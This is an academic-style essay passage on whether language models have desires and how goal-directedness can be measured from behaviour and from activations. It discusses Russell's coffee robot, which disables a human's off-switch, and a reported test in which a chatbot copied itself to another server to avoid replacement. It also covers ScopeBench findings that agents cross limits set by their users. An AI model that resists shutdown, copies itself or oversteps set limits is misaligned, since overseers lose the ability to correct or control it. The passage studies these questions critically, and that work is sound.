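Interpretationism can also count against attributing a desire. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports experiments in which models answered consistently when asked to choose between outcomes, such as different numbers of lives saved. When the models could then bring about the outcomes they had said they preferred by producing better work, the quality of their work didn't change. It did change when the prompt urged the model to try harder, gave it a role to play, or suggested that the request was harmful. A desire to save lives would explain the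 models' stated choices but not why their work didn't improve, so an interpretationist should hesitate to attribute that desire to them.

Proponents of the theory also have to identify the right desire. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, points out that if a person wrote what chatbots write, we would assume they wanted to give cooperative responses. The air traffic model could likewise want to follow its instructions rather than to keep the aircraft apart. Both interpretations predict exactly the same calls as long as it is instructed to keep the aircraft apart. Only a conflict between the two, such as an order to let the airliners converge, would show which interpretation is better.

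Someone who thinks this view attributes wants too generously can still interpret a system's behaviour in terms of desires without claiming that it really has them. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers describes chatbots as having "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the desire, which leaves open whether it really has the desire. He attributes quasi-desires to an entity that lasts as long as one conversation's memory, not to the model itself. On that view, the air traffic thread can have a quasi-desire to keep aircraft apart while another thread, running on identical weights, has one to find a cheaper wedding caterer.

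### From answering questions to having goals

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reach a much stronger conclusion without adopting any theory of what desires are. They start from what users observe. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. If someone asks for the capital of France, it tells them that the capital is Paris. They then follow a series of links:

- Anything that answers questions performs actions, since answering is an action.
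- Anything that performs actions has intentions that shape them.
- Anything that has intentions has the goal of carrying them out.

Other links lead from answers to knowledge and from knowledge to belief. In the end, they conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, on a par with humans, that has beliefs and desires and makes and follows plans.

Cappelen and Dever claim only that when we see an action, we can reasonably infer an intention behind it, and that overturning the inference would take strong evidence. This doesn't require action and intention to be linked by definition. They say that they are not functionalists, so they don't assume a desire is whatever state plays a certain causal role.

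They also reject two common replies. The first is that a chatbot is just predicting the next word. They note that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton but still has value, and that describing how a system works doesn't rule out other true descriptions of it. The same point applies to the argument that the air traffic model only calculates. The second reply is that chatbots' mistakes show they have no desires. But children refuse to answer questions, make things up and blame imaginary friends, and nobody concludes that they have no desires. So the tool-use failures that Zhu and colleagues recorded don't show that Claude had no goal, although they do weaken the evidence that it had one.

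Cappelen and Dever explain where a chatbot's aims come from by comparing it with two familiar cases. A heart aims to circulate blood because natural selection favoured hearts that did so, and a juicer aims to extract juice because its designers intended it to. Neither case fits a chatbot well, since it has no ancestors and nobody chose its weights by hand. But training, like evolution, keeps what scores well and weakens what scores badly. Cappelen and Dever call it unacceptably anthropocentric to say that evolution can create aims but training can't. Boudry would answer that weights have nothing to gain from scoring well, but that objection depends on his claim that an aim requires a stake, which Cappelen and Dever dispute.

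The argument is weak near its start, because someone who doubts that ChatGPT has intentions will also doubt that it "answers" questions in any sense that implies an intention. A parking meter tells drivers how much time they have left without intending anything. Cappelen and Dever argue at length that talk of chatbots answering is literal and sincere, and they rely heavily on the billions of exchanges in which people have taken it at face value. But most of those people were trying to do things like plan a holiday or fix a spreadsheet, and "it answered my question" was equally useful to them whether or not the chatbot intended anything.

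The chain they describe also stops at goals and never reaches desire, and the engineer already grants that the system has a goal in the weak sense. Their account of training also doesn't explain how the air traffic model would get the aim of separation, because the operators typed that in after training. At most, it explains how the model would get a standing aim of carrying out instructions.

### Why long tasks might require wanting

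AI safety offers a different argument for a thin notion of wanting. Nate Soares, of MIRI, argued in a 2023 essay that an AI's ability to finish long and difficult tasks goes together with wanting things "in the behaviorist sense", meaning that the system keeps reorienting towards some target whatever obstacles it meets. He was answering people who said that language models had turned out not to want much. He replied that the models also did badly at long projects, and he regards these as more or less the same fact.

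Soares's reasoning depends on how unpredictable the world is. Nobody can write out a complete plan for a long project, for the same reason that nobody could fill in Block's table. A system that succeeds anyway must detect when something has gone wrong and find another route to the target. Soares argues that a system that does this across enough different obstacles shows the behaviour that people describe as wanting. He gives the small example of a chess program that wins however its opponent plays, and so steers the board towards checkmate as though it had that goal.

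Soares adds that the system need not steer towards the target its developers trained it on. He worries that if training for long tasks produces a general tendency to overcome obstacles, that tendency might serve an aim nobody chose.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion below the essay. Suppose a model suggests good ways to get X whenever someone asks for X, and adapts its suggestions as obstacles appear. If it is connected to tools, it will pursue X persistently, so it wants X by Soares's definition. But someone who asks for Y instead will get equally good ways to achieve Y. If a prompt sets what the system wants, a different prompt can change it. Christiano says that the usual arguments for danger depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. Moving from "it achieves long tasks, so it wants to" to "it wants something, so it will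 resist our safety measures" uses two different meanings of "want".

This reply is strong because even if the air traffic model passed every test of persistence, the operators could still redirect it to formation flying with one line of text. Another commenter wrote that a person can come up with plans for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. One of Soares's defenders answered that this changed the question, which was whether a system can do such work without wanting anything at all. The defender thought that an AI able to answer hard and varied enough questions would probably have goals too, and that answering questions was unlikely to be the main one. That may be true, but it needs separate evidence, because success at a long task shows that something in the system is steering toward an outcome, not whether any aim would survive a change of prompt.

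Someone else in the discussion pointed out that a chess program does nothing to stop an opponent who turns the board over. It overcomes every obstacle within the game, but it cannot represent the table or the opponent's hands. So the range of obstacles a system can deal with matters as much as its persistence. A language model with tools can deal with a wider range than a chess program, and each tool the operators add widens it.

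### A robot that fetches coffee

In September 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a well-known example of how a harmless goal can lead a machine to protect itself. He was debating Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, in a public exchange on Facebook. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published an article arguing that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate.

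Russell described a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions to get as much reward as possible. The agent gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off before it finishes, and the agent can press a button that disables the human first.

Suppose the coffee is worth a reward of 1 and the chance of being switched off is 5%. If the agent leaves the human alone, it fetches the coffee 95% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.95. If it presses the button, its expected reward is 1, so an agent that maximises reward will press it. The calculation doesn't involve fear of death, hatred or a wish for power, and Russell concluded that leaving such emotions out of a machine does not prevent the behaviour.

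Now suppose the designers subtract a penalty $c$ from the reward whenever the agent presses the button. In general, with a task worth $v$ and a chance $p$ of being switched off, the two options are worth

$$V_{\text{allow}} = (1-p)\,v \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{\text{prevent}} = v - c$$

The agent will leave the human alone if $c$ is greater than $pv$. In the coffee example, any penalty above 0.05 reverses the agent's preference. With a penalty of 0.1, pressing the button is worth 0.9 and leaving the human alone is still worth 0.95.

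| Value of task | Chance of being switched off | Expected reward if it allows this | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.95 | above 0.05 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.80 | above 0.20 |
| 10 | 5% | 9.50 | above 0.50 |

LeCun replied, in essence, that designers would include the penalty. He thought people would have to be extraordinarily stupid to build a superintelligent machine with an open-ended objective and no safeguards, and compared it to building cars without brakes. If unforeseen bad behaviour appeared, they could add new terms to the objective, much as education and law shape people. He also observed that the robot would stop trying to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee. As a last resort, people could build a second machine whose only job was to stop the first.

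Russell said that designers already give powerful systems the wrong objective. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook used to select content to maximise clicks and stopped when it saw the harm. Russell took this as an example of the mistake LeCun said nobody would make, while LeCun took it as an example of people noticing a problem and fixing it. The case supports both of them, since Facebook chose a bad objective and was able to change it, but it doesn't settle what would happen with a system that could prevent the change.

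The table shows why the disagreement lasted. LeCun is right that a simple penalty can reverse the preference, but a penalty of 0.1, which is ample for one cup of coffee, fails once the task is worth 10. It also covers only the button the designers thought of, so an agent that could lock the door instead would need another penalty. Russell preferred to make the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it would avoid disturbing things when it didn't know how much people valued them. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who moderated the exchange, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, whereas Russell was not.

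Russell's example is clearer about wanting than about danger. The agent prefers staying on only because of its preference for coffee, and both preferences are just numbers in a calculation, yet they are enough to make it disable someone. But the example assumes an agent that maximises a fixed reward, and the air traffic model isn't obviously such an agent, because it receives no reward while it works. Whether it would interfere with an operator who tried to stop it has to be learned from its behaviour, not from Russell's arithmetic.

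### Survival as a derived goal

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, applies the same reasoning to current chatbots. In the 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, he says any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Even if nobody gives it the goal of surviving, "it will derive this goal".

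In a lecture in July 2025, Hinton said that a chatbot had copied itself to another server after researchers told it that they were going to replace it. He took this to show that it really didn't want to be shut down. Quanta's writer checked the transcripts from Apollo Research, which ran a test of this kind, and found that the researchers had told the model to advance renewable energy at all costs and said that nothing else mattered. They had also given it a company email explaining that its replacement would abandon this goal and describing how the model could copy itself. Hinton said that he had relied on a paragraph in an Anthropic document.

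These instructions make the example much weaker, but it is still relevant. Nobody told the model to preserve itself for its own sake, and copying itself served the goal it had been given. That is roughly the pattern Hinton predicts, although the researchers had supplied most of the reasoning. The example is poor evidence that chatbots want to survive as people do. If the prompt had said that the replacement would promote renewable energy better, the same goal would have given the model a reason to accept being replaced.

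The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta that the general argument makes a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works. If you ask a person for a cup of coffee, he doesn't gather all the world's resources so that nobody can stop him. Russell could reply that people have many other desires, which act like the penalties in his example, and that a machine with only one goal would lack them. But then the argument applies only to machines that pursue one goal single-mindedly, and the evidence on tool use suggests that language models are more easily distracted than that.

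Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, makes a different objection. He takes the enactive approach, which holds that minds grow out of the way living things maintain themselves. A cell must keep taking in material through its membrane while holding itself together, and it dies if it gets the balance wrong, so things are good or bad for it. But what a chatbot writes makes no difference to whether the chatbot continues to exist. Di Paolo thinks a machine could care about survival if it constantly had to keep its own body going, but it would then put surviving ahead of our tasks. For example, it might ask to postpone a job until the next day because it was starting to overheat.

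If he is right, no system can come to care about its survival by working out that survival is useful. But Hinton's warning doesn't depend on the system caring. The coffee robot presses the button even though it has no stake in its own existence.

### Which kind of wanting this supports

Dennett, Soares and Russell give good reasons to say that a machine can want something in the steering sense. If the air traffic system keeps finding new ways to separate aircraft as conditions change, the supervisor is right to say that it wants to keep them apart, and it is useful to say so. Whether this is a desire in the full sense depends on whether interpretationism is right. An interpretationist will say yes unless a rival explanation does better, while someone who thinks desire requires a particular kind of internal state will wait for evidence from inside the model.

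None of these arguments relies on feeling. Block's machine and the coffee robot would behave the same whether or not they felt anything, so their behaviour alone can't show that they do. The arguments also don't show that an aim belongs to the system itself. The coffee robot aims to stay on only until its errand is done, and the air traffic model may aim to keep aircraft apart only while a particular sentence is in its context. Christiano's objection matters most to people who worry about loss of control. An aim that isn't the system's own can be dangerous while it lasts, but operators can replace it if they notice the problem in time and the system doesn't prevent them.

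## Can goal-directedness be measured from behaviour?

If wanting comes in degrees, as Dennett thought, it should be possible to say how much more goal-directed the air traffic system is than a thermostat. Several groups of AI researchers have tried to calculate this from a system's behaviour alone. They measure steering, the least demanding sense of "want".

### Beating a random guess

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the intentional stance. It counts a system as directed towards a goal if assuming that the system pursues that goal helps us predict its choices, and it scores the system by how much the predictions improve.

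In one example, a mouse is in the middle of a small grid, with cheese either to its left or to its right. An observer who knows nothing about the mouse can only give each direction a probability of one half. An observer who assumes that the mouse is after the cheese can predict its direction better, if the mouse usually goes towards the cheese.

To calculate the score, the observer first writes the candidate goal as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, such as 1 for getting the cheese and -1 for missing it. The observer then works out how something with that goal would behave at every level of competence, from hopeless to perfect. At each level, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random behaviour that still achieves the required average utility, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the competence. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness,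 or MEG. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$\mathrm{MEG}(\pi, U) = \max_{q \in Q_U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{D}\ln\frac{q(D \mid o_D)}{1/n_D}$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's policy, the probability with which it takes each option in each situation, and $U$ is the utility function. $Q_U$ is the set of goal-based predictions, $q$ is one of them, and $\max$ selects the one that fits best. The sum covers every decision $D$. $o_D$ is what the system can observe when it makes that decision, and $n_D$ is the number of options, so a uniform guess gives each option probability $1/n_D$. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is an average over what the system actually does.

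Suppose an air traffic agent repeatedly faces two options, only one of which separates the aircraft, and it picks that one 9 times in 10. The best goal-based prediction gives the separating option a probability of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a uniform guess. The gain per decision is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 \approx 0.37$$

The gain is measured in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. Over 20 such decisions it adds up to about 7.4 nats, so the agent's choices together are nearly 1,600 times as probable under the goal-based prediction as under random guessing.

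| Separating option chosen | Gain per decision (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 times in 10 | 0.69 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.37 |
| 8 in 10 | 0.19 |
| 5 in 10 | 0 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.37 |
| 0 in 10 | 0.69 |

The scores in the bottom two rows are intentional. An agent that reliably brings aircraft together scores as high on separation as one that reliably keeps them apart, because neither record is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance, which would distinguish the two agents.

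The score also depends on how easy the goal is to reach by luck. An agent that always separates the aircraft gains 1.39 nats per decision if only one option in four would do so, but only 0.29 if three would. MacDermott and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulated grid where an agent walks near a cliff and the wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. A perfect agent's score fell as they widened the target from one square to four. The score stayed higher when they searched for the goal that best explained the agent's movements, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and so looked as if it wanted only those. Similarly, an air traffic model that always solves conflicts with a descent might look as if it wanted aircraft lower.

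### What the score leaves out

A few lines of code can score higher than the language model on this measure. Suppose sending the northbound flight down always works. A program that does so whenever the projection shows a conflict scores the full 0.69 nats per decision, while a language model that gets 9 in 10 right scores 0.37. The engineer could accept both figures and still say that neither system wants anything, since the figures rule out only random choice.

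The observer also has to decide which outcomes to score. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation counts as perfectly goal-directed if it is scored on its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against scoring a language model on the text it produces. The distances between aircraft are a better outcome to score for the air traffic model.

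Even distances can mislead an observer who ignores the instructions. Suppose the operators ask for separation in half the runs and close formation in the other half, and the model complies every time. An observer who scores the model on keeping aircraft apart gives it zero, because it does so only half the time. If the observer instead scores it on whether the distances match the instruction, it gets 0.69 nats per decision. MacDermott and colleagues make the general point that the variables must include the instruction when a system takes instructions. The two scores also bear on the dispute between the supervisor and the engineer, because they suggest that the model's steady aim in these runs is to comply.

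Finally, the supervisor couldn't calculate the score from the log alone. MacDermott and colleagues' method requires running other policies in the same environment to see what they achieve, which for air traffic means using a simulator. The researchers tested it only on small problems and warn that the calculation may be impractical for large ones.

### Agents and devices

An earlier proposal deals better with the few lines of code. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's record. On one, the system is a device, which follows a rule that links what it senses to what it does. On the other, it is an agent, which acts more or less efficiently to reach some goal. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives

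$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the record averaged over many possible goals, and $M_d$ is its probability averaged over many possible rules.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle simply turned at each wall, the device explanation was strongly favoured, although an onlooker might have said that the triangle wanted to avoid walls. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was favoured by about 940 to 1. The agent explanation was also favoured when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough.

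In another run, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon and then turned back for the green one. The agent explanation was much more probable than the alternative if it allowed for changes of goal, and much less probable if it did not. The result therefore depends on which goals and rules the observer thinks to include. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective.

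By this test, the air traffic program that sends the northbound flight down at every conflict is a borderline case, like a thermostat, because its rule and its goal are about equally short. The language model looks more like an agent. Orseau and colleagues give the similar example of the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead. It is much easier to describe by its goal than by its weights. But nobody can run the full comparison for such a system, because it would mean considering every rule a computer could follow.

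### Using the abilities a model has

A system can score well on MacDermott and colleagues' measure because it pursues the goal steadily or because it is very capable, and score badly for lack of either. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

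$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\bar{R}_{\text{actual}} - \bar{R}_{\text{random}}}{\bar{R}_{\text{able}} - \bar{R}_{\text{random}}}$$

$\bar{R}_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result on the task, $\bar{R}_{\text{random}}$ is the average that random actions would achieve, and $\bar{R}_{\text{able}}$ is the best average that the model's relevant abilities allow. A model that does no better than chance scores 0, and one that makes full use of its abilities scores 1.

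Suppose random instructions would resolve 20% of conflicts, the air traffic model's measured abilities predict 80%, and it actually resolves 50%. It has closed half the gap between chance and what it could do, so it scores 0.5. The same calculation allows a fair comparison with formation flying, even if that task is much harder:

| Task | Chance | Abilities predict | Actual result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
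| Keep airliners apart | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Bring aircraft into formation | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.9 |

With these invented figures, the model succeeds less often at formation flying than at keeping airliners apart, but it uses much more of its ability when flying in formation. Its failures to keep airliners apart would then look less like a lack of skill.

Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. The researchers set four tasks and separately tested the abilities that each task required.

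| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as tall as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite actions that went wrong and irrelevant text | The same, and building a given arrangement |
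| Combined | Do the same without being told the heights | All of the above |

For the first task, they measured each model's error when its only job was to estimate one block's height. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and stacked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. They took the builder's average result over 10,000 simulations as what the model could have achieved.

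Eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025, with 30 runs each per task for three, four and five blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then started building without doing so, and its towers were not the best possible.

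High ability did not always go with high goal-directedness. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a given arrangement, but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes on that task, but they scored very high for goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed.

Everitt and colleagues chart the scores but don't give the numbers. *GDM paper*, a forum comment on the study, gives scores above 95% for Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 and above 70% for GPT-4, but doesn't name the task. It describes the measure as mostly saturated. If so, these tasks can reveal little about whether newer models are more goal-directed.

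The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues also had the models build a tower that kept falling down and let them give up whenever they liked. The order was similar on this task, except for the Gemini models. This suggests that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model, though eight models stacking blocks are a narrow basis for that claim. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they were still well below what its abilities predicted.

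A long context could also have hurt the models on the larger tasks. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when given the whole task at once, so context length alone does not explain the shortfall.

A model may instead have stopped measuring because it was also pursuing something else. Developers often train models to be brief and to finish promptly, and Everitt and colleagues point out that such training could conflict with stacking blocks precisely. Because they measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, a low score could come from a strong trained disposition that competes with that goal.

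### Can such a measure be objective?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured from behaviour. In one of its examples, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that doesn't care are each placed in a grid with no cheese, and both can do equally well by wandering at random. Similarly, a working air traffic system and a broken one behave the same way when there are no planes.

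MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives zero in such cases. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that no behaviour could score above zero there, so the score doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. MacDermott and colleagues would agree, since they describe the score as evidence and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. The example shows that a low score doesn't prove a goal is absent, but it doesn't undermine the measure itself.

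Their argument about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. The air traffic model might aim for 5 nautical miles between aircraft, for no collisions, or for whatever the instruction asks. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that makes it harder to tell such goals apart. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it must score at least as high on the intermediate outcome. So if the model's instructions affect passengers' safety only by changing the distances between aircraft, the model can never score higher for aiming at safety than for aiming at distance.

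Rajcic and Søgaard also object that real agents respond to one another. If two mice are after the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. The calculation then needs methods from game theory, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The same difficulty would arise if an air traffic model handed flights to a neighbouring sector run by another such model.

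Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, rather than a property of the system alone. That seems right, but it doesn't make the score arbitrary. A car's speed also depends on what we measure it against, and two people who both measure it against the road will get the same figure. Similarly, two observers who agree on a goal, a set of outcomes and a baseline should get the same score for the air traffic model. The comparison is imperfect, because physicists have a rule for converting a speed measured against the road into one measured against a passing train, and nobody has a similar rule for goals. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

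Some researchers doubt that looking inside a system would measure goal-directedness much better than observing its behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. But networks with very different weights can do the same task, and researchers who study language models usually examine a model's activity while it runs, so this result is only weak evidence against that approach.

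### Two goals with the same record

Suppose one observer thinks the air traffic model aims to keep aircraft apart, and another thinks it aims to keep the projection tool's list of conflicts empty. In normal operation the list is accurate, so every instruction that separates two flights also removes an entry. Both observers predict the same calls however many conflicts they watch, so both goals get the same score.

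Then a flight's transponder, the device that reports its position, fails and the flight disappears from the list. Another pilot radios that he can see an aircraft dangerously close. A model whose goal is to keep aircraft apart should turn one of them, but a model whose goal is only to empty the list has no reason to act. The observers couldn't have predicted from the earlier record which the model would do.

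Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that similar uncertainty remains even when the observer knows the AI's goal. They assume that the AI always chooses what it expects to work best, that its beliefs about the results of its choices are correct in the setting where people have observed it, and that the observer has unlimited data from that setting. But the observer can't see why the AI expects its choices to work, and those reasons can affect what it chooses in other settings.

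Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Among the patients seen so far, A works for 40% and B for 60%. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the earlier patients had. If the AI has one set of beliefs about causes, it expects A to work for 20% of the new patients and B for 80%, so it will choose B. If it has another set, which fits the earlier data exactly as well, it expects A to work for 80% and B for 40%, so it will choose A.

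Bellot and colleagues also work out when an observer can rule out a choice. In this simple case, with a yes-or-no outcome and no further information about the patient, the observer can be sure that the AI won't choose A only if

$$P_B(z, \text{recovers}) + P_A(z, \text{does not recover}) > 1$$

where $z$ is the new blood pressure level. The first term is the share of patients on B who had that level and recovered, and the second is the share of patients on A who had it and did not. In the example these are 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 0.6. Since only 40% of the earlier patients had that level, neither term could exceed 0.4, so no results among those patients could have settled the question. The new condition would have to cover more than half of the cases already observed.

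If the AI learns that conditions have changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any choice. Uncertainty about the goal also widens the range. In the example, an AI that aims at recovery could expect A to beat B by at most 0.4 for the new patients. If it aims at a stand-in for recovery that is present in at least 90% of the patients who recover, the limit rises to 0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the stand-in relates to recovery, there is effectively no limit.

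### Changing the circumstances on purpose

The best reply to these results is that observers can switch off a transponder in a simulator instead of waiting for one to fail. Suppose they do this 20 times, and in 18 of the runs the model separates the aircraft even though its list of conflicts is empty. The hypothesis that it aims to keep aircraft apart gains about 7.4 nats, as in the earlier example, while the hypothesis about the list gains nothing.

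Bellot and colleagues' own mathematics supports this by showing that observing an AI in several environments narrows the range of things it might do in a new one. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate true goals, which keep predicting behaviour when conditions change, from spurious ones that only fit the conditions so far. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests of this kind to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those that store information about goals.

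This reply is limited because testers can vary only the conditions they think of. A system whose goal differs from keeping aircraft separated only during a volcanic eruption will pass every test without one. Each test still rules out some other possible goals. Before relying on the system when a transponder fails, the supervisor needs to have tested it with failed transponders, but she doesn't need to rule out every other conceivable goal.

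### Newer models

Everitt and colleagues studied models that are old by 2026 standards. Zhu and colleagues' results allow a rough calculation for a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. After a temporary tool error, Claude reached 75.5% with a warning and 49% without one. If we assume that chance is zero and that 75.5% is what Claude was able to do, it used about 65% of its ability without the warning. This is not a proper measurement, because the warning also gave Claude information.

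*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines an agent's route-finding on a grid together with its internal activity. It found that there was still no established method for reliably attributing goals. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests something narrower, whether agents stay within limits set by their users when a task gives them a reason to cross them. The researchers ran 30 tasks with and without such limits. The models' capability ranged from 12.2% to 81.1%, and an automatic check found violations in 4.4% to 32.2% of the runs with limits. When a judge also read the full records, the estimates rose to between 13.3% and 65.6%.

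*ScopeBench* covers whether a model respects the boundaries its operators set, though it does not measure goal-directedness. A score based only on the distances between aircraft would miss this. An air traffic model could keep every pair of flights apart by sending some of them through airspace that the operators had told it to avoid, and it would look just as goal-directed on that score as a model that stayed out.

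## Is a goal represented inside the model?

We can't infer what produces a model's behaviour from a high score for goal-directedness. Training might have given the air traffic model thousands of small tendencies, such as lowering the northbound flight when two flights converge at the same height, or turning the slower one when there is traffic below. Together these tendencies might keep aircraft apart in almost every situation, even though nothing in the model represents separation as the outcome to achieve. Another model might have a single state that represents this outcome and work out each instruction from it, yet the two models could produce identical logs.

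An interpretationist would attribute the same desire to both models. Representationalists hold that beliefs and desires are internal states with content that cause behaviour, so for them only the second model could want the aircraft to stay apart. The difference could also matter to an engineer, who might need to alter only one state to make the second model bring aircraft together, but would have to alter thousands of tendencies in the first.

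### Reading a model's activations

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Unlike the model's weights, activations change with the input. To build a probe, researchers record the activations for many inputs, label each input with the fact they want to detect, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations alone. For the air traffic model, the label might be whether two flights are about to come within 5 miles of each other.

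Goldstein and Levinstein use the example of Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers didn't give it the rules or describe the board, but they could use probes on its activations to identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

This doesn't prove that the model keeps track of the board. Its activations might contain only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned enough about Othello to compute the board from them. Or the activations might encode the board without this affecting the model's output. Millière and Buckner therefore describe this kind of evidence as only correlational. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes as expected. When researchers changed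 Othello-GPT's activations to "flip" a square, the model began predicting moves that were legal on the altered board. So the model does use its information about the board, although later research suggests that it also relies on a collection of separate rules of thumb.

Another problem is that a probe for an assigned goal might detect only the wording of the instruction and nothing that directs the model's actions, because activations carry information about the text the model has read. Suppose researchers record the air traffic model's activations under two instructions, one to keep aircraft apart and one to bring them into formation. A probe could probably identify the instruction with almost perfect accuracy, but so could a program that searched the prompt for the word "apart".

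### A language model on a grid

Raghu Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion weights, by having it navigate square grids one step at a time. In the prompt, they gave it the whole grid as text, with symbols for walls, open cells, the agent and the goal, and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

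The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells wide. Their wall density ranged from 0, an open room, to 1, a maze with no circular paths. The researchers made 10 grids for each combination of size and density and ran the model 10 times on each. They stopped any run that reached one and a half times the length of the shortest route.

The model made more mistakes on harder grids. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves were on a shortest route, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Every move was correct in open rooms, compared with 66.6% in the densest mazes. A purposeful agent with limited ability would show the same pattern.

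Arghal and colleagues then changed features that should make no difference. They rotated the grids, reflected them, swapped their rows and columns, and exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. The model therefore passed this test, which is similar to changing the order of the tools when testing tool choice.

The model could also complete an intermediate step. When a locked door blocked the route, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. On average, less than 3% of its moves were wrong, but 75% of the wrong moves went towards the key. In another set of grids with two equally short routes, only one of which had a key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the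 goal 71.4% of the time on these grids, slightly less often than the 75.5% on matching grids without a key.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how keys work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before opening a door. Testing the model with a prompt that didn't mention keys would help separate these explanations. In either case, something besides the shortest route influenced the model's moves.

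### What the probes found

The researchers recorded activations just before the model began its written reasoning and again just after it finished. In one test, they used probes to predict the contents of every cell. On grids 11 cells wide, a small neural network correctly identified 75.7% of the cells from the activations recorded before reasoning, while a simpler linear probe identified 39.1%. The information may be present in a form that a linear probe can't read, but a more powerful probe can also compute more of the answer itself.

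The better probe identified the agent's cell in 72% to 100% of cases and the goal's cell in 83% to 99%, depending on the size of the grid. These figures overstate its accuracy, because it often gave neighbouring cells the same label. When it was limited to a single cell, its prediction was on average less than two steps from the correct one, even on the largest grids. It was much less accurate at identifying walls.

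Other probes estimated the distance to the goal and predicted the model's next ten moves.

| What the probe had to do | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Name the contents of each cell | 75% correct | 60% correct |
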